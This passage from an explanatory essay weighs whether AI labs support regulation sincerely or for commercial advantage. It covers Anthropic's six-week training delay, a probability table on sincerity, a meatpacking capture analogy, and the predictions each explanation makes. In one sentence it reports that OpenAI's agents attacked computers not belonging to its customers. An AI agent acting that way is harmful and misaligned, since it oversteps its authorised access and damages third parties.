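- **Protection from present harms.** Birhane and colleagues would ask what happened to rules on privacy, discrimination and workers' rights. The bill would leave states' general laws in place. It could still harm the public if legislators passed it and then considered AI dealt with.
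- **Prevention of catastrophes.** The labs would ask whether the law made a disaster less likely. By this standard the bill might serve both them and the public, unless it replaced stronger state rules.

The shortened White House review comes closer to meeting the test than either of these cases. National security officials wanted 90 days to examine new models, some companies wanted 14, and the government settled on 30 after the reported calls to Trump. The main weaknesses in the case for capture are Musk's and Meta's denials and the possibility that Trump shortened the review because he feared losing ground to China. The review was voluntary in both versions, so the public may have lost less than the difference between 90 and 30 days suggests.

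### Is a six-week delay evidence of sincerity?

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, but The New Indian Express points out that none of them named a rate at which to slow down.

Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November, when Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release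 of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it is moving technical staff to safety work during the delay, and that Amodei called such setbacks "costly delays".

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would mean giving up about as much progress as Anthropic made in 12 weeks of 2025.

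The benefit to everyone else may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and other labs can keep training models. The delay is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's motives than about its effect on global safety.

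Even as evidence of motives it has limits, because a company that only wanted to look responsible might also have ordered a delay. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere company would order such a delay 60% of the time:

| Chance that an insincere company would also delay | Probability that Anthropic is sincere, given the delay |
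|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 60% | 50% |

Even an insincere company would have had some reason to make the announcement. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors didn't punish the company. Sacks had already argued that slowing down would be good business, since a damaging cyberattack could expose a lab to huge lawsuits and customers prefer predictable models. The New Indian Express objects that customers can't be relied on to enforce safety, because OpenAI's agents attacked computers that didn't belong to its customers.

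Sacks's prediction supports Anthropic only up to a point. The company slowed down 11 weeks after his challenge, without waiting for new rules. But Sacks also said that slowing down wouldn't be purely altruistic, so on his view the delay can't prove its motives were good. A longer delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic would be harder to explain as good business.

### When belief and advantage coincide

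Sincere concern and commercial advantage can support the same rule. People worried about AI's risks founded Anthropic and recruited others who shared their concern. Amodei says many candidates joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then often become interested in the practice. A firm that has already paid for a large safety team also loses less than its competitors when the law requires one, even if its founders never planned that advantage.

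Albergotti judged in 2025 that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincere but thought the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Both can be right. Executives may also find the evidence for a rule more convincing when the rule would help their company.

American meatpacking is an older example. The largest Chicago packers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it helped them regain access to European markets. In 1906 they mainly fought over who should pay for it, and taxpayers continued to do so. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* presents this as capture, and cites the economist Patrick Newman's argument that the system extended compliance costs to smaller competitors. But consumers could have benefited too, whatever the packers' motives. Whether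 inspection served the public depended on how well the inspectors worked, who paid them and what it cost small firms. AI audits raise the same questions, whether or not the labs are sincere.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others don't:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The labs want weak rules | They praise regulation in public and ask for softer definitions, deadlines and penalties in private | Wei and colleagues describe such a gap between public and private positions, but OpenAI has also publicly asked for stricter rules |
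| The labs want rules that shut out rivals | They oppose exemptions for smaller companies and seek limits on open models | Both labs' plans exempt most small companies, and OpenAI has warned against restricting open models |
| The labs want effective rules | They support a rule even when it costs them more than their competitors | Anthropic delayed training voluntarily, but no law has yet tested this |
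| The companies are fighting one another | A company changes its position when its place in the race changes | Meta and xAI opposed a regulator that they thought would help the leaders |

The labs' comments on the government's secret testing standard would be a good test of the weak-rules explanation. If the labs publicly supported testing but used those comments to ask officials to raise the threshold for a dangerous result, critics would have the kind of evidence they lack for SB 53. The rivalry explanation would be easier to test if Meta or xAI took the lead. If that explanation is right, the new leader's executives should become more interested in frontier rules that hold back competitors, and Anthropic and OpenAI should become less interested in them.

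OpenAI's August request to California is weak evidence for either explanation. A company that wanted effective rules might have made the request, but so might one that had already paid for the safeguards and wanted its competitors to pay too. A lab's request for a safeguard would be more informative if a competitor had adopted it and the lab had not.
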